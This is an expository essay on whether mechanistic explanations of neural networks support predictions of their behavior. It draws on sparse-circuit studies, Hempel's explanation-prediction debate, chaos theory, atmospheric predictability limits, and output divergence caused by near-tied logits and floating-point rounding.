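# Does Understanding a Neural Network's Mechanism Let Us Predict Its Behavior?

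## What counts as understanding a network, and what is there to predict?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. An automatic procedure tunes these settings on examples until the function does something useful, such as continuing a text or naming the object in a photograph. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behavior by finding the computations inside it, and many of its practitioners hope that these explanations will let them predict what a network will do. How reasonable that hope is depends on what counts as an explanation and what they want to predict.

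### From weights to a mechanism

The settings are the network's weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed after training. An input enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies the list by a block of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the new list to the next block. Each stage is called a layer. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

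A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its forward pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. Separate software picks one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. Repeating these steps on the longer text each time is called generation.

Training starts from random weights. The training program measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, computes which way to change each weight to reduce the error, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this with new examples. The result is a file of numbers with no explanation of what they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and knowledge of the models' internal workings has lagged behind their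 abilities.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of closing the gap. The team, at OpenAI, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of parts and connections that can do a given task. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

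The circuit for choosing a closing quotation mark has twelve parts and nine connections, and it works in two steps. Early in the network, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model favors.

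Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested their circuits by freezing parts of the model at their average activation. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but it performed much worse when they froze only the circuit. Such tests measure causal faithfulness, the degree to which the parts named in an explanation actually produce the behavior. Philosophers of science would call such a circuit a mechanism, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of entities and activities organized to produce a phenomenon. The work was slow, though. Each of the three circuits the team interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

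### Five things one might want to predict

Running the model is enough to find out how it will close one particular string, so nobody needs the circuit for that. Researchers can read every weight, compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment exactly and intervene at any point, yet they still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange paradox of the field. Researchers can see all the arithmetic but do not know the algorithm it implements, much like a physicist who can see and move every atom but has no chemistry.

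A prediction of a network's behavior has to offer something that a single run of the network does not. Otherwise the weights would already be a perfect theory, since they are enough to compute the output for any given input. A prediction might cover many inputs at once, cover inputs that nobody has at hand, take less work than the run, or be made before the network exists. At least five different prediction targets meet this requirement.

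The most demanding in its detail is the exact output. For a program a thousand tokens long, a correct forecast has to get a thousand successive choices right, each of which depends on the ones before. (Knowing the laws of a system completely does not guarantee this kind of success, as weather forecasters have long known.)

A weaker demand is to predict the distribution of outputs, such as how often the program will work over many runs of the same request. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model from the system. The model is the network, which only turns a text into probabilities for the next token. The system is the model together with the software that samples tokens, calls tools and feeds results back. Mechanistic explanations concern the model, but users interact with the system, so even a perfect account of one forward pass is not enough on its own to predict whole texts.

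We can also try to predict the rule that a network follows on new kinds of input. Researchers call inputs like those in the training data in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically out-of-distribution. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability testing did not reveal this problem. But researchers found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about those neurons can see why a label would fool the model and expect other labels to do the same.

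The probability of a rare failure is a separate thing to predict, because a network can follow a sensible rule on almost every input and still fail on a few. If it fails on one request in a million, ten thousand random tests have about a one percent chance of finding a failure, but a service that handles ten million requests a day will have about ten failures daily. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

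The last target is the outcome of training: how good a network will become, which abilities it will acquire and when. These predictions are made before there are finished weights to examine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats predicting newly learned abilities as a separate problem from predicting behavior in unseen situations. Work on predicting new abilities is less developed. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and have worked less on how and why those mechanisms form.

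Success with one target does not guarantee success with another. Someone may know that two percent of the programs a model writes will crash without knowing which ones, or be able to explain every crash so far without knowing the crash rate.

### When an explanation supports a forecast

In a second circuit from the OpenAI study, the explanation helps predict the model's behavior. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it sits inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the lists nest. A later head applies a threshold to this measure, and the model writes two brackets when the measure is above it.

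We can work out on paper that averaging should make the model fail on long lists. One opening bracket among ten tokens contributes a tenth of its signal to the average, but among a hundred tokens it contributes only a hundredth. On a long enough list, the average should fall below the threshold, and the model should close a nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model failed in this way. The complete model, with all the parts outside the circuit restored, also did, as did ordinary models of similar ability whose weights had not been forced to zero.

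That forecast was more than a lucky guess because the explanation covered cases its makers had not yet observed and gave a scale, with the signal shrinking in proportion to the length of the text. Many explanations give no scale, so we can't tell how wrong their forecasts may be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must also choose how to measure that precision.

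Finally, there was reason to think that the mechanism would still operate on long lists. The averaging head gives nearly equal weight to every token whatever the text contains, so length alone should not stop it. There is less reason to expect the quotation-mark circuit to operate the same way outside its task. The team found that across the whole body of training text, some of the circuit's parts kept a single meaning and others did not, so on unfamiliar text the same neuron may be part of a different computation.

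### Are explanation and prediction the same thing?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether a good explanation must also be a forecast. The classic case for saying so comes from Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). On his account an explanation is an argument. Its premises are statements of particular fact, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, and its conclusion E describes the event:

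C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ together imply E.

The argument explains the event by showing that it was to be expected given those facts and laws. Someone who had the same argument early enough could have used it to predict the event. Explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed this in 1948, and it became known as the symmetry thesis.

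Hempel's best examples show why the idea appealed. The physicist Evangelista Torricelli proposed that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet because the air has weight and pushes the water up the pipe only until the two pressures balance. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of mercury only 34/14 feet high, a little under two and a half feet, and it does. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air overhead, and Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying one up the Puy-de-Dôme. Hempel cautioned that even in such cases, laws and present facts never suffice for a forecast, which also needs the premise that nothing will interfere in the meantime. An astronomer who predicts the position of Mars, for example, assumes that no unexpected comet will hit it.

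Critics attacked both halves of the thesis. Michael Scriven challenged the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction, arguing in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains the species that exist without forecasting those to come. Hempel replied that people confuse the story of evolution with the theory. Saying that dinosaurs appeared and later died out only describes what happened. A theory that really explained their extinction, with enough detail about their surroundings and competitors, would have made it at least probable in advance. Douglas responds to Scriven in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that evolutionary theory makes many predictions, such as which fossils lie in rocks of which age, even though it doesn't predict the next species.

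Scriven's other example, paresis, is harder to dismiss. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose syphilis went untreated, so the infection seems to explain it. Yet only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so the right forecast for any one of them is that they will not. Hempel objected that the infection alone explains paresis no better than buying a ticket explains winning a sweepstake. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, judges that the example counts against the thesis for statistical explanations but not for those that rest on strict laws. An engineer who has found the mechanism behind a network's rare failure is in much the same position as a doctor who knows what causes paresis. The mechanism explains the failures that occur, but the engineer can't predict their rate without also knowing how often the triggering conditions arise.

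The other half of the thesis, that every good prediction could serve as an explanation, held up less well. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Sailors could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton identified the cause. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the obvious diagnosis that an explanation has to cite causes. Hempel left this half of his thesis open.

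A probe can predict a network's behavior without identifying its cause, much as a barometer predicts a storm. Probes are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Sharkey and colleagues warn that they pick up correlations rather than causes. A probe may forecast errors well for as long as the correlation lasts, but testing whether it has found a cause requires intervening on the network. For example, freezing the parts of the quotation-mark circuit stopped the model from closing strings correctly, which is evidence that those parts help cause the behavior.

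Some explanations are available only in hindsight. When a bridge collapses and inspectors blame metal fatigue, the collapse itself may be their only evidence that the fatigue was bad enough to cause it. Hempel accepted such explanations and called them self-evidencing, but nobody could have used them to predict the event. Someone who traces a strange answer back through a network can easily end up with one. Douglas also reports the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding often comes from hindsight and overconfidence. Her own remedy is to give up the symmetry between explanation and prediction but keep the link to testing. An explanation need not have predicted the event it explains, but it should generate new predictions that can fail. The bracket circuit meets this standard because it was first used to explain how the model succeeds and then to predict where it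 would fail.

### Two definitions, and whose understanding it is

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what they mean by understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that attention is shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

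Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Predicting behavior on arbitrary inputs is a very demanding standard, but the definition can be met without it. An engineer who can remove an unwanted behavior by editing the right component would qualify, even if they could not predict the edited model's next answer.

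Ayonrinde and Jaburi set conditions on the explanation itself. It must concern the model rather than the surrounding system, refer to things that really exist rather than convenient fictions, trace the causes from input to output without gaps, and be open to refutation. They also want its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer, so agreement on outputs alone is not enough. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by using Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Describing this network as adding and taking the remainder predicts every correct answer it gives, but does not describe how the network computes them.

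The definitions differ less in practice than they seem to, because a falsifiable explanation has to predict something. Still, an explanation can closely match the activations on the inputs studied and give no reason to trust it on others. Such an explanation is valid under the second definition but may not count as understanding under the first, since nobody can yet do anything with it.

Neither definition specifies who has to understand the network. Kästner and Crook treat a system as opaque relative to a particular person, given what that person knows and wants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe understanding something as compressing it into a form that exploits its regularities, but they point out that a zip file is also compressed and doesn't help anyone understand its contents. The compression has to suit the concepts of whoever receives it. They therefore base the whole enterprise on a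 conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize.

Prediction could succeed even if that conjecture is false. A computer might calculate how often a network will fail from an explanation with a million terms, too many for any person to hold in mind. An engineer who wants the probability of a rare failure may need only a trustworthy number. An explanation that a person can understand is more useful when the hard part is knowing what to ask. For example, someone had to think of sticking a label on an apple before anyone could calculate how CLIP would classify the labeled apple.

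## Why can a system with fully known laws still be unpredictable?

A forecast needs a rule for how a system changes and a description of the system's present state. Even when the rule is simple and fully known, small errors in the description may grow at every step until the forecast is useless. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it stays within bounds and small differences between its states grow exponentially on average. The theory of chaos, much of which comes from weather forecasting, can be used to estimate how far ahead a forecast stays useful.

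### How fast an error grows

The logistic map is a standard example. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.3, the sequence continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225. The rule involves no randomness, and anyone with a calculator can continue the sequence.

Suppose someone measures the starting value slightly wrong, as 0.300001. After one step the two sequences differ by 1.6 millionths, and after the next five steps by 4.4, 1.3, 5.2, 20 and 65 millionths. The difference shrank at one step and nearly quadrupled at others, but over all six steps it grew about as much as it would have by doubling each time (2⁶ = 64).

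The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of this growth. If two runs start a distance δ apart and are δₙ apart after n steps, then

λ = (1/n) ln(δₙ/δ)

in the limit of a very long run and a very small δ. Differences grow on average if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693, which corresponds to doubling at every step. To see why, write x as sin²(πy/2). The rule for y is then to double it if it is below one half and otherwise to replace it with 2 − 2y. This rule is known as the tent map, after the shape of its graph, whose two straight sides have slopes of 2 and −2. Any small difference in y therefore doubles at each step.

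The exponent leads to a formula for the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast's error exceeds a stated tolerance. An error that starts at δ and grows at the average rate is about δe^(λT) after T steps. Setting this equal to the tolerance Δ and solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With a starting error of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1, the logistic map's horizon is ln(100,000)/ln 2, or about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends it only to about 37 steps. Because the starting error is inside a logarithm, every further factor of a million adds only another 20 steps. A forecast of step 1,000 would need a starting value correct to about 300 decimal places. Loosening the tolerance also extends the horizon only logarithmically.

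The formula is a rule of thumb, because systems with the same exponent can behave very differently. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, compares a system whose errors double at every step with one whose errors halve at nine steps out of ten and grow by a factor of about half a million at the tenth. Both have the same exponent, but the second allows excellent forecasts most of the time. Some chaotic systems pass through regions where every small error shrinks, so a forecast for a later time can be more accurate than one for an earlier time.

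The exponent also describes how infinitely small errors grow over infinitely long runs, so strictly speaking it doesn't limit how much a real error grows in a limited time. A neural network's forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Researchers who treat layers as time steps therefore have to use finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure the same growth rate over a fixed number of steps.

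### Lorenz's convection model

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that chaos can arise in a very simple description of a moving fluid. He studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X gives the strength and direction of the fluid's circulation, while Y and Z describe its temperature. When Lorenz solved the equations on a computer, the solution spiraled around one of two states of steady circulation, crossed over to the other, and kept switching between them at irregular intervals.

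The height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next, and the circulation reversed after any peak above a critical height. When Lorenz plotted each peak against the next, the points formed a tent shape, which he idealized as the tent map. Someone who had never seen the three equations could have forecast the peaks from this plot. But the slope of the tent's sides was greater than 1 in magnitude everywhere, so a small error in the height of one peak would grow from peak to peak. Forecasts made from the equations face the same limit.

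Lorenz also argued more generally that a system that stays within bounds but never settles into repetition must be unstable, meaning that some small differences grow large. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in, and if small differences stayed small, it would then approximately repeat its past. The atmosphere seems to be such a system, and Lorenz concluded that no method can predict its sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of its present state. He was cautious about applying the argument to the atmosphere, partly because it has been observed for only a limited time. Lorenz (1982) later pointed out that lack of repetition is evidence of instability but doesn't show how far ahead forecasts become useless.

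### When better measurements stop helping

A better measurement always extends a forecast of the logistic map, if only a little. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that this is not true of the atmosphere. He divided fluid systems into two classes, as Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) explain in *Atmospheric predictability*. In the first, forecasters can make the error at any future time as small as they like by making the starting error small enough. In the second, where he placed the atmosphere, the error at a given time cannot fall below a certain limit unless the starting error is exactly zero.

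Lorenz's reason was that air moves in eddies of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the small ones. An error in a small eddy soon becomes as large as it can get, which makes the forecast of that eddy no better than a guess. By then the error has spread to eddies about twice as large, where it grows more slowly, and this step repeats up to the largest weather patterns. In Lorenz's model, halving the eddy size multiplies the time a step takes by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

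Suppose that the last stage, at the largest size, takes five days. The stage before it takes 3.15 days, the one before that 1.98 days, and the total for an error that begins at an arbitrarily small size is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Instruments fine enough to track the five largest sizes of eddy would allow forecasts of about 12.2 days. Tracking a sixth size would add half a day, and tracking all the smaller sizes as well would add less than one more day. These gains add up to a finite total, so better instruments could never extend the forecast beyond 13.5 days. In the logistic map, by contrast, halving the starting error always adds one more step to the forecast.

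The factor of 0.63 comes from how the atmosphere's energy is spread across eddy sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when eddy size halves, and let E(k) be the energy at that wavenumber. The only combination of the two with units of time is 1/√(k³E(k)). If E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), the case Lorenz considered relevant to the atmosphere, this time shrinks as k^(−2/3), or by a factor of about 0.63 each time k doubles. If E(k) fell off as k⁻³, every stage would have the same length, so the series would grow without limit and better measurements would always extend the forecast.

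Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, say the primary objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that does not naturally belong to it. According to Leung and colleagues, Rotunno and Snyder also showed that the choice of equation matters much less than the spectrum.

A second objection comes from a theorem about the closely related Navier–Stokes equations in two dimensions. Under this theorem, the error at any given time is at most a fixed multiple of the starting error, which would put these flows in Lorenz's first class. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at the size of the multiple. With an energy spectrum like the atmosphere's, the multiple keeps growing as the description includes finer eddies, until they are so small that the fluid's viscosity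 smooths them out. Measuring the whole atmosphere that finely is impossible in practice, so forecasters still face the barrier.

Small eddies may not be what limits forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit storm forecasts before errors from the smallest scales can spread to larger ones. In that case, better measurements of the large-scale pattern would still improve forecasts.

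In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) roughly estimated that errors in the smallest atmospheric motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, these cause errors of about one degree and one meter per second in the larger motions. The larger errors double every three days, which suggests an absolute limit of a few weeks for predicting day-to-day weather. Later estimates are similar. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) cite a limit of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if forecasters cut today's starting errors to a tenth. They also cite more detailed simulations that give limits of 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

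Vonich and Hakim also challenge these limits. They used GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state of 732 forecasts from 2020 to bring each one closer to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts then kept some skill for 33 days.

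The experiment shows that starting states with such long-lasting forecasts exist, but forecasters could not have found them this way at the time, because the adjustment needs the later weather as an input. When the team gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network, the error fell by at most 21 percent. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

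### Errors in the rule

Flaws in the forecasting rule produce model error, which remains even when the starting state is exact. The logistic map shows how this happens. Suppose that a forecaster knows the starting value perfectly but uses 3.999999x(1 − x) as the rule. The first step is wrong by at most a quarter of a millionth. That error then doubles like any other, and every later step adds a new one. If ε is the largest error that a single step can introduce, the total after T steps is at most about

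ε(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1)) = ε(2ᵀ − 1),

which passes 0.1 after about 19 steps. A perfect starting value hardly helps, because after one step the forecast is slightly wrong anyway. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, a study of neural networks that learn to predict how their surroundings change, derives a similar horizon for learned rules. It is the earlier formula with the error of a single step in place of the starting error.

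In practice the two kinds of error are hard to separate. Smith gives the example of a weather model that divides the atmosphere into cells tens of kilometers wide. Many different states of the real atmosphere, with different futures, correspond to the same state of the model. The model therefore has no single correct starting state, even with perfect instruments. Judd and Smith (2004) found that ignoring even small imperfections in a model can make forecasts systematically worse.

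Researchers know a neural network's input and weights exactly, so the starting state adds no uncertainty. But an explanation of the network's mechanism is a simplified rule, and whatever it leaves out is a source of model error. For example, the circuit for closing quotation marks has twelve parts, and a forecast based on it will be slightly wrong if the rest of the model has any influence on the output. If later steps amplify such errors, even a very accurate simplification will eventually predict the wrong output.

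A simplified rule works much better when differences shrink over time. If each step reduces existing errors by a quarter and adds a new error of at most ε, the total never exceeds ε(1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 4ε, so the forecast stays only slightly wrong however long it runs. How useful a simplified mechanism is therefore depends on both how much it leaves out and whether small differences grow or shrink in the system.

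### Different horizons within one system

A system can amplify some differences and shrink others, so some of its quantities can be predicted much further ahead than others. In Lorenz's 1969 model, motions the size of cumulus clouds could be predicted up to about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days, and the largest patterns a few weeks.

Wang tested this idea on a system with four components designed to behave differently. One doubled an angle at every step, so its exponent was ln 2, like that of the logistic map. A second shrank differences by a quarter at every step. A third rotated steadily, and a fourth never changed. Wang trained a neural network to predict one step of the system, then ran it on its own predictions for 90 steps and recorded how long its predictions for each component stayed within various error tolerances.

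The chaotic component was predictable for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the tolerance, while the shrinking one was predictable for all 90 at every tolerance. The rotating and constant components were also predictable for all 90 steps, except at the strictest tolerance, where the range was roughly 40 to 90. The network had learned the chaotic rule well, with an exponent of 0.690 to 0.692 against the true 0.693. Its forecasts of that component failed early because the component was chaotic. Wang knew from the start which component was which, but forecasters usually have to discover which quantities in a system are predictable.

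Quantities that the true system keeps constant, such as the total energy of an isolated system, are especially easy to forecast. If a forecasting rule changes such a quantity by at most η at each step, the errors add up rather than multiply, so the total error after T steps is at most Tη. With an error of one millionth per step, the total takes at least 100,000 steps to reach 0.1. If the rest of the system is chaotic, the forecast of its exact state may fail long before then.

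Averages can also stay predictable for longer than details, which is why forecasters can say something about the climate at times too far ahead to predict the weather. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz treats weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment, and climate as the statistics of its states over a long period. He distinguishes two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting how the statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. This may be possible beyond the limit of weather prediction if something that changes slowly, such as sea surface temperature, influences the weather, but its range is also finite.

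Predictions of the second kind describe how the statistics depend on conditions, such as how the climate would differ if the air held twice as much carbon dioxide. A forecaster can make them without knowing the weather on any particular day, because they do not directly concern the order in which atmospheric states occur.

The same contrast appears in the logistic map. If we know the starting value to only six decimal places, we can't predict whether the thousandth number in the sequence will be below 0.1. But for almost every starting value, about 20.5 percent of the numbers in a long sequence are below 0.1 (the exact fraction is (2/π) arcsin √0.1), and the average of the whole sequence is one half. Errors in the starting value therefore don't affect these statistics.

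Averages can also be hard to predict. Lorenz describes systems with two or more possible climates, where chance may decide which one lasts forever. Other systems keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another, so even a long record can be a misleading guide to what comes next. Lorenz concluded that predictions of the second kind become harder as those of the first kind become easier. If next year's average is predictable because the climate is in a lasting unusual phase, a one-year simulation is a poor sample of the long-term climate, so researchers have to simulate a much longer period.

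### What chaos leaves possible

A chaotic system can still be deterministic. Two runs of the logistic map with the same starting number and the same rounding agree at every step. Anyone who can copy the exact state and rule can learn the outcome by running the copy. The prediction horizon limits forecasts that rely on an approximate starting state or an approximate rule.

Chaos is different from computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to reach a distant step is to calculate every step before it. The logistic map is chaotic, but the formula xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀) gives step n directly, although it magnifies an error in x₀ just as much as the step-by-step calculation does. Most chaotic systems have no such formula, and a positive Lyapunov exponent also makes some general methods for speeding up a calculation ineffective. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize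 Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) shows that a family of methods for dividing a long sequence of steps among many processors works well when the largest exponent is negative, but is too slow to be useful when the system is unstable.

Events in a chaotic system can also be explained after they happen, even when they could not have been predicted long before. In Lorenz's convection model, a reversal of the circulation can be explained by the last peak in Z, which was above the critical height. Predicting that reversal from measurements taken fifty peaks earlier would have required far more decimal places than the measurements had. This is a practical difficulty for Hempel's claim that an explanation could have served as a prediction. The laws are the same before and after the event, but the other facts the explanation needs may become known precisely enough only shortly before the event.

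## How far ahead can a network's output be forecast?

Anyone with a language model's weights can copy its state exactly, whereas weather forecasters can only estimate the state of the atmosphere. Forecasts of the model's output can still fail, because computer arithmetic or a simplified account of the mechanism introduces small errors. How much these errors matter depends on whether the network amplifies them, first within one forward pass and then over the many passes that produce a text.

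### Inside one forward pass

With layers as the time steps, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over K layers is

Λ = (1/K) ln σ,

where σ is the largest factor by which the K layers together can stretch a tiny perturbation. With an exponent of 0.5 over 12 layers, for example, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by e⁶, or about 400 times. Perturbations in other directions grow less.

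Sensitivity also varies from input to input. Storm and colleagues (2023) computed these exponents for trained classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. According to Farid, they found ridges of high exponents running between the classes in the space of possible inputs. A small change to an input can switch the class the network assigns to it if the input lies on a ridge, but not if it lies far from one.

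Farid measured how training changes sensitivity in two small language models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The smaller has 6 layers and 70 million weights, and the larger has 12 layers and 160 million. Training made individual layers much more sensitive. The average exponent of a single layer, after subtracting the overall growth of the activations, rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger.

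The sensitivity of the whole pass rose far less. Farid's exponents imply that, in both models, the layers together could stretch a perturbation by at most about 200 times before training and about a thousand times after it. The directions that each layer stretched most became less aligned with those of the next layer during training, so a perturbation that one layer stretched strongly was mostly not of the kind that the next layer stretched. If each layer's most stretched direction had fed straight into that of the next, the trained six-layer model would have stretched some perturbations around a hundred million times. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and larger models may behave differently.

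Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed small perturbations through a model with 1.5 billion weights. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer amplified them, while normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size, counteracted this growth. A second model with 3.8 billion weights gave similar results.

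In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied networks that apply one attention layer repeatedly. They found that normalization also lowered the largest exponent in these networks, and that the networks that performed well had a largest exponent close to zero, where small differences neither grow nor shrink much.

In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the size of a perturbation was almost exactly proportional to its starting size. Halving a small error therefore halves its effect, and a forecast of the next token's probabilities gets worse only gradually as the error grows. Sudden failures come after the forward pass, when a token is chosen from those probabilities.

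### How a near-tie splits two texts

After each forward pass, the software picks one token and discards the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores, known as logits, of 5.0 and 4.9. A perturbation that moves each score by 0.01 cannot change their order, so the software adds the same token and the model's next input is the same text. In the logistic map, by contrast, the small difference would have kept growing.

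If the top two logits are 5.000 and 4.999, the same perturbation can reverse their order. If it changes the leading token's logit by e₁ and the runner-up's by e₂, the order reverses when e₂ − e₁ is larger than the original gap between them. The software then adds a different token, and because every later token is computed from the changed text, the two continuations usually diverge.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, checked this by running a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100 math problems in two number formats. The outputs differed on 59 of them. Where the outputs first differed, the median gap between the two leading logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. On matched problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The outputs diverged when the leading logits were close enough for the error to change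 which one was chosen. The error that had built up across the layers did not itself distinguish the two groups.

A perturbation can also persist without immediately changing the output. Inference software stores the activations computed for earlier tokens, and the model uses them through attention when it computes later ones. When Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt, the model at first wrote the same text as before, but the change persisted in the stored activations until it reversed a near-tie between candidate tokens many tokens later. The team then limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed and the two texts stayed identical, whereas with long windows the prompt remained in the window and the texts eventually diverged.

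How long two texts stay together depends on how often tokens flip. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of flipping, the chance that the texts still agree after n tokens is 0.999ⁿ. It falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 690 tokens.

After 2,000 tokens about 14 percent of pairs would still agree, and after 30,000 practically none would.

Extra precision extends a forecast much further here than in a chaotic system. If near-ties of every small size are about equally common, the chance of a flip is proportional to the size of the perturbation, so making the perturbation ten times smaller typically keeps the outputs in agreement for ten times as long. In the logistic map, the same improvement adds only three or four steps, because the predictability horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

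### Rounding errors and what it costs to remove them

In practice the perturbations often come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. GPUs, the chips that run language models, split long sums into pieces. The split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Batch size can vary with how busy the service is, so a model can compute slightly different logits for the same request.

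Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences for four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used greedy decoding in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's outputs differed across the setups on more than 90 percent of problems in a math test. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far finer rounding, its outputs differed on 2.2 percent.

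In one of the near-ties they recorded, at a point where two BF16 outputs diverged, one setup gave "know" a probability of about 50 percent and "have" about 44 percent. Another setup gave both about 46.6 percent, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

The differences could affect results as well as wording. On a set of 30 competition problems, the reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, and its response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. A model of the same size that was not trained for long reasoning varied by 1.7 points and about 200 tokens. Longer responses have more chances for the top token to flip, and Yuan and colleagues observed that the two most likely tokens in reasoning models are often nearly tied.

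Switching number formats can change a network's output even on identical hardware. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, in six models on three sets of math and programming problems. The two formats produced different outputs for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the problem set.

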